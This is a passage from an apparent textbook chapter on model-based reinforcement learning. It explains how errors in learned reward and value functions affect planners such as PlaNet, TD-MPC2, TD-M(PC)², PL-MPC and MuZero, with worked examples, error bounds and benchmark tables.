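In the heated room, one wrong value is enough to change the planner's choice. From 21 °C, the true two-step costs are 24 for "on, on", 7 for "on, off", 4 for "off, on" and 5 for "off, off", so the planner chooses "off, on" and leaves the heater off for the first step. Suppose, as before, that a network has learned the temperature part of the cost from a log that stops at 22 °C. It is right everywhere except at 23 °C, where it returns 0 instead of 4. The plan "on, off" passes through 23 °C, so its predicted cost falls from 7 to 3 and it becomes the best plan.

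The controller heats the room to 23 °C, lets it cool to 22 and then 21 °C, and heats it to 23 °C again. Although the thermometer and the dynamics model are right throughout, each three-step cycle has a real cost of 7. With the correct cost function, the controller would have followed a cycle with a cost of 4.

The controller can correct this mistake if it keeps learning, because visiting 23 °C adds the true cost to the log. PlaNet allows for such corrections because it collects new episodes with its own planner. An overestimated cost is harder to correct. Suppose the log has no data above 21 °C and the network predicts a cost of 5 at 22 °C, where the true cost is 1. The room then cycles through 20, 19 and 21 °C, again at a real cost of 7 per round, and never reaches the temperature that would expose the error. Adding random noise to the actions helps because it sometimes takes the system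 to states the planner would not choose.

The controller can also overheat the room even if its cost function is perfect. If it reads the thermometer through a camera, glare might make the encoder infer 19 °C when the room is at 21 °C. The best plan from 19 °C starts with heating, so the room again ends up at 23 °C. To tell the two faults apart, an engineer can feed the true temperature into the cost function. If the output is still wrong, the fault is in the learned cost; otherwise, it is in the inferred state.

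In an RSSM, the two faults are harder to separate because of how the reward head learns. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* points out that its reward head trained on posterior states, which incorporate the observation that followed the action. The planner applies the head to prior states, which are predicted without that observation, so a head that fits its training data perfectly can still do badly during planning.

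That study's planner scored plans with learned predictions of reward and termination, and its return on LunarLander could collapse while prediction kept improving. The return collapsed in some training runs but not in others with identical data and settings. The authors computed 108 statistics from the models and logged data, but none passed their test as a predictor of collapse, and they withdrew an earlier claim to have found one. They did not establish whether the reward head caused the collapse.

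### A bound with two terms

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a bound that keeps the two errors apart. Let $z$ be the correct latent state at some step of a plan and $\hat z$ the predicted one. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward head. Adding and subtracting $\hat r(z)$ gives

$$|\hat r(\hat z) - r(z)| \;\le\; |\hat r(\hat z) - \hat r(z)| + |\hat r(z) - r(z)|.$$

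The first term on the right comes from the wrong state and the second from the wrong head. Suppose the head's output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the latent space, and the head is never off by more than $\epsilon_R$ when it receives the correct state. As before, let $\delta$ be the largest one-step prediction error. If the starting state is correct, the dynamics don't stretch errors and there is no discount, the state is off by at most $k\delta$ after $k$ steps. Summing over a horizon of $H$ steps, Song and Cai obtain

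$$|\hat J - J| \;\le\; K\delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2} + \epsilon_R H.$$

For $H = 12$ this comes to $66K\delta + 12\epsilon_R$. If $K\delta$ and $\epsilon_R$ are equal, the two terms are the same size at three steps, and the state term is 5.5 times as large at twelve. A system that works from images can rarely avoid an error $e_0$ in the starting state, which adds another $12Ke_0$.

The reward head still matters. The bound uses the head's largest error over all latent states, including unrecorded ones, so a low error on held-out data is only weak evidence that $\epsilon_R$ is small. In the room example, the learned cost was exact at every logged temperature but off by 4 at 23 °C. The bound is also weak for rewards that change suddenly. If the reward jumps from 0 to 1 when a ball drops into a cup, an accurate head has a very large $K$, and a tiny error in the ball's position can remove the whole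 reward.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated the effect of errors in the predicted state by applying the true reward to predicted states. In their small grid world, the planner had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the 12 state variables, such as a colour and the positions of moving distractors, had no effect on the task. Wang and colleagues added noise to otherwise perfect predictions. The planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes when the noise was on irrelevant variables and in 37% when it was mostly on relevant ones, although the total prediction error differed by only 1%.

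Which errors matter also depends on the task. Noise in the colour was harmless until Wang and colleagues made the colour determine which of two goals was correct. A loss like PlaNet's image term weights every pixel equally, regardless of the task.

### Where predicted returns go wrong

In Atari games, most steps give no reward and a few determine the score. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, examined whether the errors in predicted returns are spread over a whole rollout or concentrated in those few steps. They tested three published families of world models that generate video frames, along with some models of their own, on 26 games.

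Each test started from a real moment of play and the actions recorded after it. The world model predicted 60 frames for these actions, and the game emulator replayed the same actions to produce the true frames. For each game, Liu and Tang trained a detector to determine from two successive frames whether the player had gained or lost points and whether the episode had ended. The detector had no memory, so replacing one predicted pair of frames with the true pair changed the return only at that step. They replaced the pairs around true rewards and endings, and compared the result with that of replacing the same number of pairs at random.

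Replacing the event frames removed a median of 70% of the error in the return, compared with 17% for random frames. It did better than random replacement in 39 of the 44 model-game combinations that passed the reliability checks. For one model on Freeway, a game about crossing a road, replacing an average of 2.8 of the 60 steps removed 69% of the error.

The median pixel error of the event frames was 0.85 times that of the other frames, and replacing the frames with the largest pixel errors removed only 15% of the return error. A designer who judged these models by their videos would therefore miss most of the error in their returns.

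The detector read real frames reliably, so most of this is a wrong-state error, meaning that the predicted frames lacked the event. Few of the missing events were just late. A baseline model that Liu and Tang trained on Freeway showed 9% of the reward events at the right step, and allowing a shift of up to eight steps raised this only to 15%. A diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, showed 94% at the right step after training on the same data.

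The result also held when Liu and Tang used the models' own reward heads instead of the detector. Event frames did better than random ones in all 25 combinations whose heads were reliable on real frames. The choice between detector and reward head can still matter, as in Boxing, where one model's frames gave a predicted return of 6.67 when the true return was 2.31. With the detector, most of the excess came from steps without a scoring event, but with the model's own reward head, most of the error was at the events.

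None of the published results are for PlaNet, whose reward head predicts reward from a latent state instead of finished frames. The closest comparison is an RSSM that Liu and Tang trained on Breakout. Event frames removed 44% of its error, and random frames removed 6%. On control tasks, which are more like PlaNet's, the advantage of event frames over random frames was 54 percentage points for a cartpole with rare rewards and 8 for the ball in a cup.

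These errors also affected the choice of plan. Liu and Tang had the models rank eight plans from each of 150 game states. Replacing the event frames improved the ranking in all seven combinations that passed the checks, and the median loss from choosing the top-ranked plan fell from 0.565 to 0.141 on a normalised scale.

In 33 of the 44 combinations, the error came mainly from true events the model missed, and in only five did it come mainly from steps with no event. A missed reward makes a planner pass over a good plan, while an invented reward makes it favour a bad one. The tests used recorded actions or a choice among eight plans, whereas PlaNet compares 10,000 sequences for every decision and moves its search towards the highest-scoring ones. Invented rewards could therefore matter more in PlaNet than these counts suggest.

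## Learning the value of what lies beyond the planning horizon

PlaNet's planner ignores rewards beyond its twelve-action horizon, so its score doesn't favour actions whose benefits come later. Many later systems keep the horizon short and add a learned terminal value, which is MPC's terminal cost with the sign reversed.

Replanning at every step doesn't remove the need for a terminal cost. Reiter and colleagues note that the best policy for a finite horizon generally changes as the end approaches, unless the terminal cost is the optimal value function. Each new MPC plan has the same length, so the controller never gets closer to the end of its plan, and without a terminal cost it always acts as if the task were about to stop. With the optimal value function as the terminal cost, the finite-horizon problem has the same solution as the infinite-horizon one.

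### The terminal cost in classical control

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, engineers can calculate the ideal terminal cost exactly. Bertsekas works through the case of a single state $x$, the deviation from a target. It moves according to $x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k$, and each step costs $q x_k^2 + r u_k^2$. The lowest achievable total cost from $x$ is $K^* x^2$, where $K^*$ is the positive solution of the Riccati equation

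$$K = F(K) = \frac{a^2 r K}{r + b^2 K} + q.$$

This is the Bellman equation restricted to quadratic functions.

Let $a = 2$ and $b = q = r = 1$, so that the deviation doubles at every step if the controller does nothing. Then $K^*$ is $2 + \sqrt 5$, or about 4.236. A one-step planner with terminal cost $\tilde K x^2$ chooses $u = -2\tilde K x/(1 + \tilde K)$. If $\tilde K$ is zero, it chooses $u = 0$ and the deviation keeps doubling, because any nonzero input adds to the cost and the plan ends before the reduction in deviation is counted.

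A longer plan with zero terminal cost is equivalent to a one-step plan with a better $\tilde K$, obtained by applying $F$ once for each extra step.

| Steps planned | Equivalent $\tilde K$ | Deviation multiplied per step by | Real total cost, divided by $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | infinite |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.333 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.238 |
| Unlimited | 4.236 | 0.382 | 4.236 |

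Control theorists want a guarantee that the controller won't end up in the first two rows. One sufficient condition is that the terminal cost $\tilde J$ satisfies

$$\tilde J(x) \;\ge\; \min_u \big[\, g(x,u) + \tilde J(f(x,u)) \,\big]$$

for every state, where $g$ is the stage cost. In words, the best single step must pay for itself by lowering the terminal cost at least as much as the step costs. In the example, every $\tilde K$ of 4.236 or more satisfies the condition, although any $\tilde K$ above 1 already gives a stable controller.

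The total cost of any stable policy also satisfies it, so an engineer can start from a crude controller. The rule $u = -1.2x$ has a total cost of $6.78x^2$, 60% above the optimum. A one-step planner that uses $6.78x^2$ as its terminal cost has a total cost only 2% above the optimum. Bertsekas calls this method rollout and describes it as simple and very reliable.

In this example, overstating the remaining cost is much safer than understating it. Understating cost corresponds to overstating value in a system that maximises reward, and learned value functions often overstate value. The analogy is loose, though, because Bertsekas's stability argument mainly concerns undiscounted problems.

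### Lookahead as a Newton step

Newton's method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent and solving the simpler equation. Bertsekas shows that a one-step planner does this to the Bellman equation. In the example, the planner's choice of $u$ corresponds to the tangent of $F$ at $\tilde K$. The point where this tangent meets the diagonal, where input equals output, gives the real cost of the resulting policy.

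Near the solution, Newton's method roughly squares the error. A $\tilde K$ of 3 is 1.236 too low, but the resulting policy costs only 0.097 more than necessary. A $\tilde K$ of 4 is 0.236 too low, and the excess cost falls to 0.002. At $\tilde K = 1$ the tangent runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it, so the two-step planner has infinite cost.

Only the first step of the plan acts as the Newton step. The later steps improve its starting point, so a designer can simplify them, for example by replacing random disturbances with typical values. Bertsekas warns against approximating the first step in the same way. He attributes most failures to a terminal cost too far from the optimum for Newton's method to work. If the network is too small to represent a good terminal cost, more data won't help, and the designer needs a larger network or a longer lookahead.

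He assumes that the planner's model is correct. His argument is weaker when the dynamics model is learned, because each extra step of lookahead also adds prediction errors.

### AlphaZero as model predictive control

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, plays chess and Go using the rules of the game as a correct model. It searches through possible moves and countermoves, uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops, makes one move and searches again after the reply. Bertsekas points out that this is the structure of MPC, with the position evaluator as the terminal cost. The correspondence would be closer if AlphaZero could predict its opponent's moves perfectly.

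AlphaZero learns its evaluator by playing against itself. A game of chess gives no reward until it is over, so unless the search reaches the end of the game, the network supplies the entire score. The designer's reward (win, draw or loss) therefore affects most decisions only through training, even though AlphaZero knows the rules exactly. MuZero, the subject of the next section, also replaces the rules with a learned model.

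Training also produces a policy network that can choose a move without any search, but AlphaZero plays much better with search than this network does alone. Bertsekas attributes the difference to the Newton step and considers training secondary. He also mentions a chess program that reached grandmaster level with one-step lookahead and a 270-million-parameter evaluator. That result fits his mathematics, since an accurate terminal cost reduces the need for lookahead, but it weakens his case for ranking search above training.

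### How the horizon limits value errors

LOOP, a method that Sikchi, Zhou and Held published in 2022, came with a bound on what an inaccurate terminal value can cost. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, restate it. Let $\xi$ be the largest difference between the learned value and the optimal value $V^*$, $\epsilon_p$ the loss from an imperfect search, and $C$ a term for errors in the dynamics model. A planner with horizon $H$ then falls short of the optimal return by at most

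$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\,C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \xi\,\right].$$

With a perfect model and a perfect search, only the value error remains. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a value error of 1, the bound gives the following.

| Horizon | Largest possible loss of return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 198 |
| 3 | 65 |
| 12 | 16 |
| 30 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

The factor $\gamma^H$ stays close to 1 at short horizons, since $0.99^3$ is 0.97. Most of the improvement comes from the denominator $1 - \gamma^H$, which is almost three times as large at three steps as at one.

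The model term is

$$C = \epsilon_m \left[ R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + H \gamma^H V_{\max} \right],$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $V_{\max}$ the largest value. Suppose $V_{\max}$ is as large as it can be, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The model's whole contribution to the bound then simplifies to $2\gamma R_{\max}\epsilon_m/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the horizon drops out. Even a one-step plan applies the value function to a mispredicted state, and in the worst case this misjudges the entire future. If values vary less than that, the model term grows with the horizon, and the designer has to trade value errors against model errors.

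Two details limit how far the bound applies to learned systems. Its derivation assumes a known reward function, so the errors of a learned reward head would add to the bound. In addition, $\xi$ is the error relative to the value of the *optimal* policy, so a network that perfectly predicts the return of a mediocre policy can still have a large $\xi$.

### Learning a value from its own estimates

The simplest way to learn a value from experience is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the program moves its estimate for $s$ towards a target:

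$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate $V(s)$ moves toward the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. The target adds one measured reward, $r$, to the program's own discounted estimate of the next state's value. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

In the heated room, the two-step controller cycles from 21 to 20 to 22 °C and back, with rewards of −1, −3 and 0. Every estimate starts at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 1, so each target replaces the old estimate. After one cycle, the estimates for 21, 20 and 22 °C are −1, −3 and −0.9. After two, they are −3.7, −3.81 and −3.33. They gradually approach the true values of −13.65, −14.06 and −12.29. An error in one state's estimate spreads in the same way to the states that lead to it.

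These values depend on the policy, the discount and the reward used in training. The faulty controller from the previous section, which kept returning to 23 °C, has a value of −25.5 at 21 °C in the same room with the same cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ instead of 0.9, the value of 21 °C under the good controller is −133.7. The dependence on the reward matters when a designer later changes it.

The discount is often a technical choice. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) set it according to episode length, using 0.99 for episodes of 500 decisions and 0.95 for episodes of 100. At 0.99, a reward 100 decisions ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 decisions ahead for less than 1%. On some of their benchmarks, however, they report the undiscounted sum of rewards over the episode. Even with perfect networks, the planner could therefore favor a plan that scores lower on the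 benchmark.

### From POLO to TD-MPC2

POLO (Lowrey et al., 2018) combined a planner with a learned terminal value but assumed an accurate dynamics model. LOOP learned both the dynamics and the value, and kept the planner's actions close to those of the actor, a policy network trained alongside them. TD-MPC (2022) planned in a learned latent space, and TD-MPC2 made that system more stable and much larger.

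TD-MPC2 has five kinds of network, which Hansen and colleagues train together.

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Current observation | Latent state $z$, a vector of 512 numbers |
| Latent dynamics | $z$ and an action | Next latent state |
| Reward head | $z$ and an action | Reward of that step |
| Critic, five copies | $z$ and an action | Return from taking that action and then following the actor |
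| Actor | $z$ | Distribution over actions |

The main difference from PlaNet is the missing decoder. No part of TD-MPC2 reconstructs the observation, so the latent state only has to contain what helps to predict later latent states, rewards and returns. For short recorded sequences, training minimises

$$\sum_t \lambda^t \Big[\, \|\hat z_{t+1} - h(s_{t+1})\|^2 + \mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t) \,\Big],$$

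with separate weights on the three errors. Here $h$ is the encoder, and $\hat z$, $\hat r$ and $\hat q$ are the predictions of the dynamics, the reward head and a critic. The factor $\lambda = 0.5$ gives later steps less weight. The encoder's output $h(s_{t+1})$ counts as a fixed target, so training cannot reduce the squared error by moving the target towards the prediction. An encoder that gave every observation the same latent state would make this error zero, but such a state would be useless for predicting rewards and returns.

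CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The reward head and the critics each output a probability distribution over 101 bins on a logarithmic scale, rather than a single number. Hansen and colleagues found that the original TD-MPC, which used ordinary regression, became unstable on tasks with large rewards.

The critic's target is

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\,\bar Q(z_{t+1}, a'),$$

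where the actor supplies the next action $a'$ and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critics. Training picks two of the five copies at random and uses the lower estimate. This counteracts a known bias: the actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highest, and these include actions that the critic overrates.

### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

TD-MPC2 plans only three actions ahead. From the encoded observation $z_0$ it scores a sequence of actions as

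$$\hat J = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \gamma^k\, \hat r(z_k, a_k) + \gamma^3\, \hat q(z_3, a_3),$$

with $a_3$ taken from the actor. If every step earned the same reward and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the critic would supply 97% of this total. That share somewhat exaggerates its influence on the decision, since all the plans start from the same state and the planner only compares them. Still, the designer's formula computes no part of the score, and the part that covers nearly the whole future comes from a network trained partly on its own output.

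MPPI then searches for a sequence with a high score. Like CEM, it keeps a mean and a standard deviation for every component of every action in the plan.

1. MPPI starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step.
2. It takes 512 action sequences. The actor proposes 24 of them, and the rest come from the current distribution.
3. The dynamics model simulates each sequence, and the formula above scores it.
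4. MPPI keeps the best 64 and gives sequence $i$ the weight $w_i = \exp[\tau(\hat J_i - \hat J_{\max})]$, where $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\hat J_{\max}$ is the best score.
5. The weighted mean and standard deviation of these sequences define the next distribution.

After six rounds, or eight for bodies with at least 20 action components, TD-MPC2 draws the first action from the final distribution, executes it and plans again. With six rounds, each decision takes about 9,000 one-step predictions, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet. The critic makes the short horizon possible, and the actor's proposals give the search good starting points.

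If three sequences score 10, 9 and 6, MPPI gives them weights of 1, 0.61 and 0.14. CEM would weight all three equally if they were among the best. MPPI's weights depend on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order, so multiplying all rewards by ten would change the scores to 100, 90 and 60 and give the best sequence over 99% of the weight.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. On average it beat SAC, DreamerV3 (the third version of Dreamer) and the original TD-MPC in all four groups of tasks. It picked up objects from a varied set of 74 in more than 60% of attempts, a task the other methods failed to learn in the same time. Given camera images instead of physical measurements, it did about as well as DreamerV3. Hansen and colleagues also trained models of different sizes, each on 80 tasks at once,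 and the average score rose from 16 with one million parameters to 71 with 317 million. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based systems for continuous control, but lists robustness and reliable deployment as open problems.

### The critic and the planner shape each other's data

TD-MPC2's critic estimates the return the actor would earn if it controlled the machine. So a plan's score combines the reward it earns in three steps with the return the actor would earn afterwards. But the planner always controls the machine, and it usually chooses better actions than the actor.

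The planner also determines the data the critic learns from, because each recorded transition follows an action the planner chose. The critic's target, however, needs an estimate for the action the actor would choose next. If the planner doesn't take that action, the data contain no outcome that would correct the estimate. An error in the estimate then enters the targets for earlier states. Through the critic, it also affects the scores the planner uses to choose actions, and therefore the data it gathers next.

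Bootstrapping can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose that, in every state, the critic overrates the actor's choice by one point more than it overrates the recorded actions. If its error on the recorded actions is $E$, the training targets for those actions are too high by $0.99(E + 1)$. Training settles where $E = 0.99(E + 1)$, which gives an error of 99 points.

Lin and colleagues measured the error of TD-MPC2's critic on four tasks by comparing its estimates with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the actor alone controlled the body.

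| Task | Action components | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, run | 61 | 2,159% |

Using the lower of two estimates in the target evidently did not prevent this. The percentages need careful interpretation, because the same error is a larger percentage when the actor's return is low. They also compare the critic's estimate with the actor's return, whereas the bound above concerns the critic's distance from the optimal value.

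The critic in an ordinary model-free method can also overrate an action, but training tends to correct the error because the policy takes that action and the poor result enters the training data. A planner may predict within its horizon that the action is bad and never try it. This avoids a bad action now but leaves the error in the critic, where it can cause a bad choice from another starting state.

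Lin and colleagues also argue that the gap between planner and actor grows during training. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the gap after each round of learning. With a horizon of 3 and a discount of 0.99, the bound multiplies the previous gap by about 66. They acknowledge that the bound is loose. The measurements are better evidence than the theorem, because an upper bound that allows rapid growth does not show that it occurs.

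### Keeping the actor close to the planner

Their remedy, TD-M(PC)², changes the actor's training. TD-MPC2's actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with some randomness. TD-M(PC)² adds a reward for staying close to what the planner did. If $\mu$ is the distribution the planner used when it recorded the data, the actor minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)\,\big].$$

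The last term penalizes actions that the planner would have been unlikely to take, so the critic's targets mostly involve actions for which it has data. Unlike LOOP, which restricts the planner, TD-M(PC)² leaves the planner free to explore.

The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It brought the critic's estimates much closer to the actual returns on all four tasks. On 14 locomotion tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid with hands, the average return after two million steps was more than twice TD-MPC2's. The gain was small on seven other tasks with fewer action components, where TD-MPC2 already worked fairly well.

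In a further test on two tasks, Lin and colleagues removed the critic from the actor's objective, so that the actor only imitated the planner. This version did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the benefit on those tasks seems to have come from avoiding untested actions.

### PL-MPC and the current standing of the methods

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) introduces PL-MPC (planning-learning MPC), which builds on TD-M(PC)² and changes three more points in the loop.

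The critic's target now includes three rewards, instead of one, before it uses an estimate. The rewards come from the sampled sequence where it is long enough and from the model's predictions where it isn't. A fall two steps later therefore lowers the target directly, even if the critic hasn't yet lowered its estimates for the states in between.

The planner also subtracts a penalty from the terminal value when the critics disagree. If $u$ is the standard deviation of their estimates, the penalty is $\eta u$, where $\eta$ rises from 0 towards 0.5 as the disagreement grows relative to its recent average. When the disagreement equals that average, the planner subtracts a quarter of $u$. Hansen and colleagues had tried a related penalty on a TD-MPC2 model trained on 80 tasks from fixed data. A moderate penalty raised the score from 56.5 to 62.0, but one ten times as strong lowered it to 44.1.

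Finally, the actor gives more weight to imitating the planner's actions from episodes with high returns. The recorded rewards determine this weight, so it doesn't increase when the critic overestimates value.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues compared PL-MPC with five other methods on 13 HumanoidBench tasks. Two of the five methods, BMPC and BOOM, also train TD-MPC's actor to imitate the planner. The table gives the mean returns on six tasks and the average over all 13.

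| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | BOOM | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 161 | 891 | 651 | 928 | 922 | 911 |
| Run | 56 | 196 | 358 | 596 | 852 | 658 |
| Stair | 43 | 66 | 445 | 462 | 387 | 461 |
| Sit-hard | 152 | 744 | 576 | 740 | 821 | 635 |
| Hurdle | 13 | 86 | 165 | 331 | 199 | 466 |
| Balance-hard | 17 | 102 | 104 | 102 | 98 | 387 |
| Average of 13 | 131 | 362 | 527 | 667 | 674 | 702 |

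The figures for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 come from public logs that end after two million steps, while the other methods trained for three million. This probably exaggerates the gap between the two groups, but it can't account for results like those on the running task, where TD-M(PC)² scored more than four times as high as TD-MPC2.

PL-MPC's lead over TD-M(PC)² comes from two tasks. It raised the return from 98 to 387 on balance-hard and from 199 to 466 on hurdle. On the other eleven tasks, it scored 17 points lower on average, with the largest losses on run and sit-hard. The standard deviations across training runs were 255 on balance-hard and 200 on hurdle. On balance-hard, the best run succeeded in 51% of its test episodes, but the average was 19%.

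Combining all three changes doesn't always give the best result. On balance-hard, removing any one of them lowered the mean return. On hurdle, removing the longer targets raised PL-MPC's return from 466 to 530 and its success rate from 19% to 47%. Starting the weighted imitation later in training recovered most of the loss on sit-hard but lowered the return on hurdle. With three runs per variant, some of these differences may be due to chance.

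Boyalakuntla and colleagues also tried one trained policy from each method on a real robot arm that had to fit a wrench over a nut. With the nut size used in training, PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 attempts and TD-M(PC)² in 19. The trial shows that both controllers can work outside the simulator, but it doesn't settle which is better because the confidence intervals overlap widely.

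## MuZero: a model trained to predict only reward, value and policy

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches with a learned model instead of the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They trained the model to predict only what the search uses, namely reward, value and policy. It doesn't have to reconstruct the camera image, as PlaNet's model does, or predict the latent state that the encoder will produce at the next step, as TD-MPC2's does.

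### Three functions

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state, which the MuZero literature calls the hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a value $v$ and a policy $p$, which gives a probability for each action. In MPC terms, $h$ is the state estimator, $g$ combines the dynamics model with the stage cost, and $v$ is the terminal value. The search uses $p$ to choose which actions to try first, much as TD-MPC2 uses its actor.

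In Atari games, $h$ receives the last 32 screens and actions and compresses them into a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. In chess it receives the last 100 positions, because a draw can depend on what happened earlier in the game.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to compute positions, exclude illegal moves and stop when a game is over. MuZero's search still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position, but deeper in the tree it may include illegal moves or continue after checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. They also train it to keep predicting the same value once a game has ended.

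### One search, step by step

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree rather than comparing whole sequences of actions as CEM and MPPI do. MCTS suits problems with a limited set of actions. The root of the tree is the current hidden state, and each branch is an action that leads to another hidden state. Each simulation adds one node. For every action $a$ at a node $s$, the search records how often it has taken the action, $N(s,a)$, the average return it found, $Q(s,a)$, and the probability the policy gave the action, $P(s,a)$.

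1. *Selection.* From the root, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest selection score (below) until it reaches an action it has not yet tried.
2. *Expansion.* The dynamics function computes the reward and the next hidden state for that action. The prediction function computes a policy and a value for the new node.
3. *Backup.* The search adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the value of the new node, and updates the average return and visit count of every action on the path.

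The selection score is

$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average return, rescaled so that the lowest value found in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and has barely risen, to 1.29, after 800 simulations.

Suppose a node has two actions and nine visits. The first action has a $\bar Q$ of 0.6 after eight visits, and the second has a $\bar Q$ of 0.5 after one. If the policy assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their selection scores are 0.89 and 1.06, so the search selects the second action. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the scores are 0.98 and 0.69, and the search selects the first. The policy has less effect on an action's score as that action gains visits.

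Because of the rescaling, multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't affect this search, though it greatly changes MPPI's weights. However, one extreme value anywhere in the tree shrinks the differences between all the others.

To illustrate the backup with the heated room, suppose a simulation starts at 19 °C, heats once, then leaves the heater off once and reaches a new node at 20 °C, where the value function returns −14.06. With a discount of 0.9, the return is $-2 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times (-14.06)$, or −14.29. If the search had already tried heating from 19 °C three times, with an average return of −15, the backup raises that average to −14.82.

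MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then picks an action at random with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the action's visit count at the root and $T$ is a temperature. If three actions have 30, 15 and 5 visits and $T$ is 1, their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Late in Atari training, $T$ falls to 0.25, which raises the first action's probability to 94%.

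Each simulation uses the dynamics function once, so a decision in Atari takes 50 one-step predictions, compared with about 9,000 in TD-MPC2. The search can work with so few because the policy steers it towards promising actions. The policy also affects which action MuZero chooses. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that the visit counts approximate a compromise between high value and closeness to the policy network, so MuZero doesn't simply pick the plan with the highest learned score.

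### The training loss and its targets

For training, MuZero takes a position from a stored game, encodes it with $h$ and applies $g$ to the five actions that followed in that game. At each step $k$ it compares its predictions with what the game and the searches produced:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + \beta\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is the real reward, $z$ the value target and $\pi$ each action's share of the visits in the search at that point of the game. The last term discourages large network weights $\theta$. This loss trains all three functions jointly. The policy learns to imitate the search, so the next search starts from better action probabilities.

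In board games, the value target is the final result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. There are no other rewards, so Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term. An Atari game can last half an hour, so there the target combines ten real rewards with the value $\nu$ that the search found ten steps later:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}.$$

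With the Atari discount of 0.997, $\nu$ has a weight of 0.97 in the value target, so errors in the value function can carry over into its own targets, as in TD-MPC2. In chess, every target is the result of a game that MuZero played.

Scores also differ enormously between Atari games. To put them on a similar scale, MuZero trains on transformed rewards and values. For a positive number $x$ the transformation is

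$$\sqrt{x+1} - 1 + 0.001x,$$

which turns 100 into 9.15 and 10,000 into 109. The network spreads each transformed number over 601 bins, one for every integer from −300 to 300. A target of 3.7, for instance, becomes a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. To read off a prediction, MuZero averages over the bins and reverses the transformation.

This does not distort a certain return, but it undervalues a gamble. Suppose an action leads to 0 or 10,000 points with equal probability. Its expected return under the designer's reward is 5,000 points. A perfectly trained network would average the transformed values 0 and 109 and convert the result back to about 2,780 points, so the search would choose a certain 3,000 instead. The effect is probably modest in Atari games, which contain little randomness of their own, but no amount of training data would remove this difference between the reward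 and the learned score.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze makes more use of old games by running new searches on stored positions with the latest networks and using the new visit counts as policy targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues did this for 80% of training updates, though a DeepMind (2020) post about MuZero gives the figure as 90%. Reanalyze changes only the policy and value targets and keeps the recorded rewards.

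### Results and successors

In 2019, the strongest chess and Go programs searched using the known rules, and the strongest Atari programs learned without a model. MuZero did well at both the board games and Atari. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, despite using a smaller network at each node of the search.

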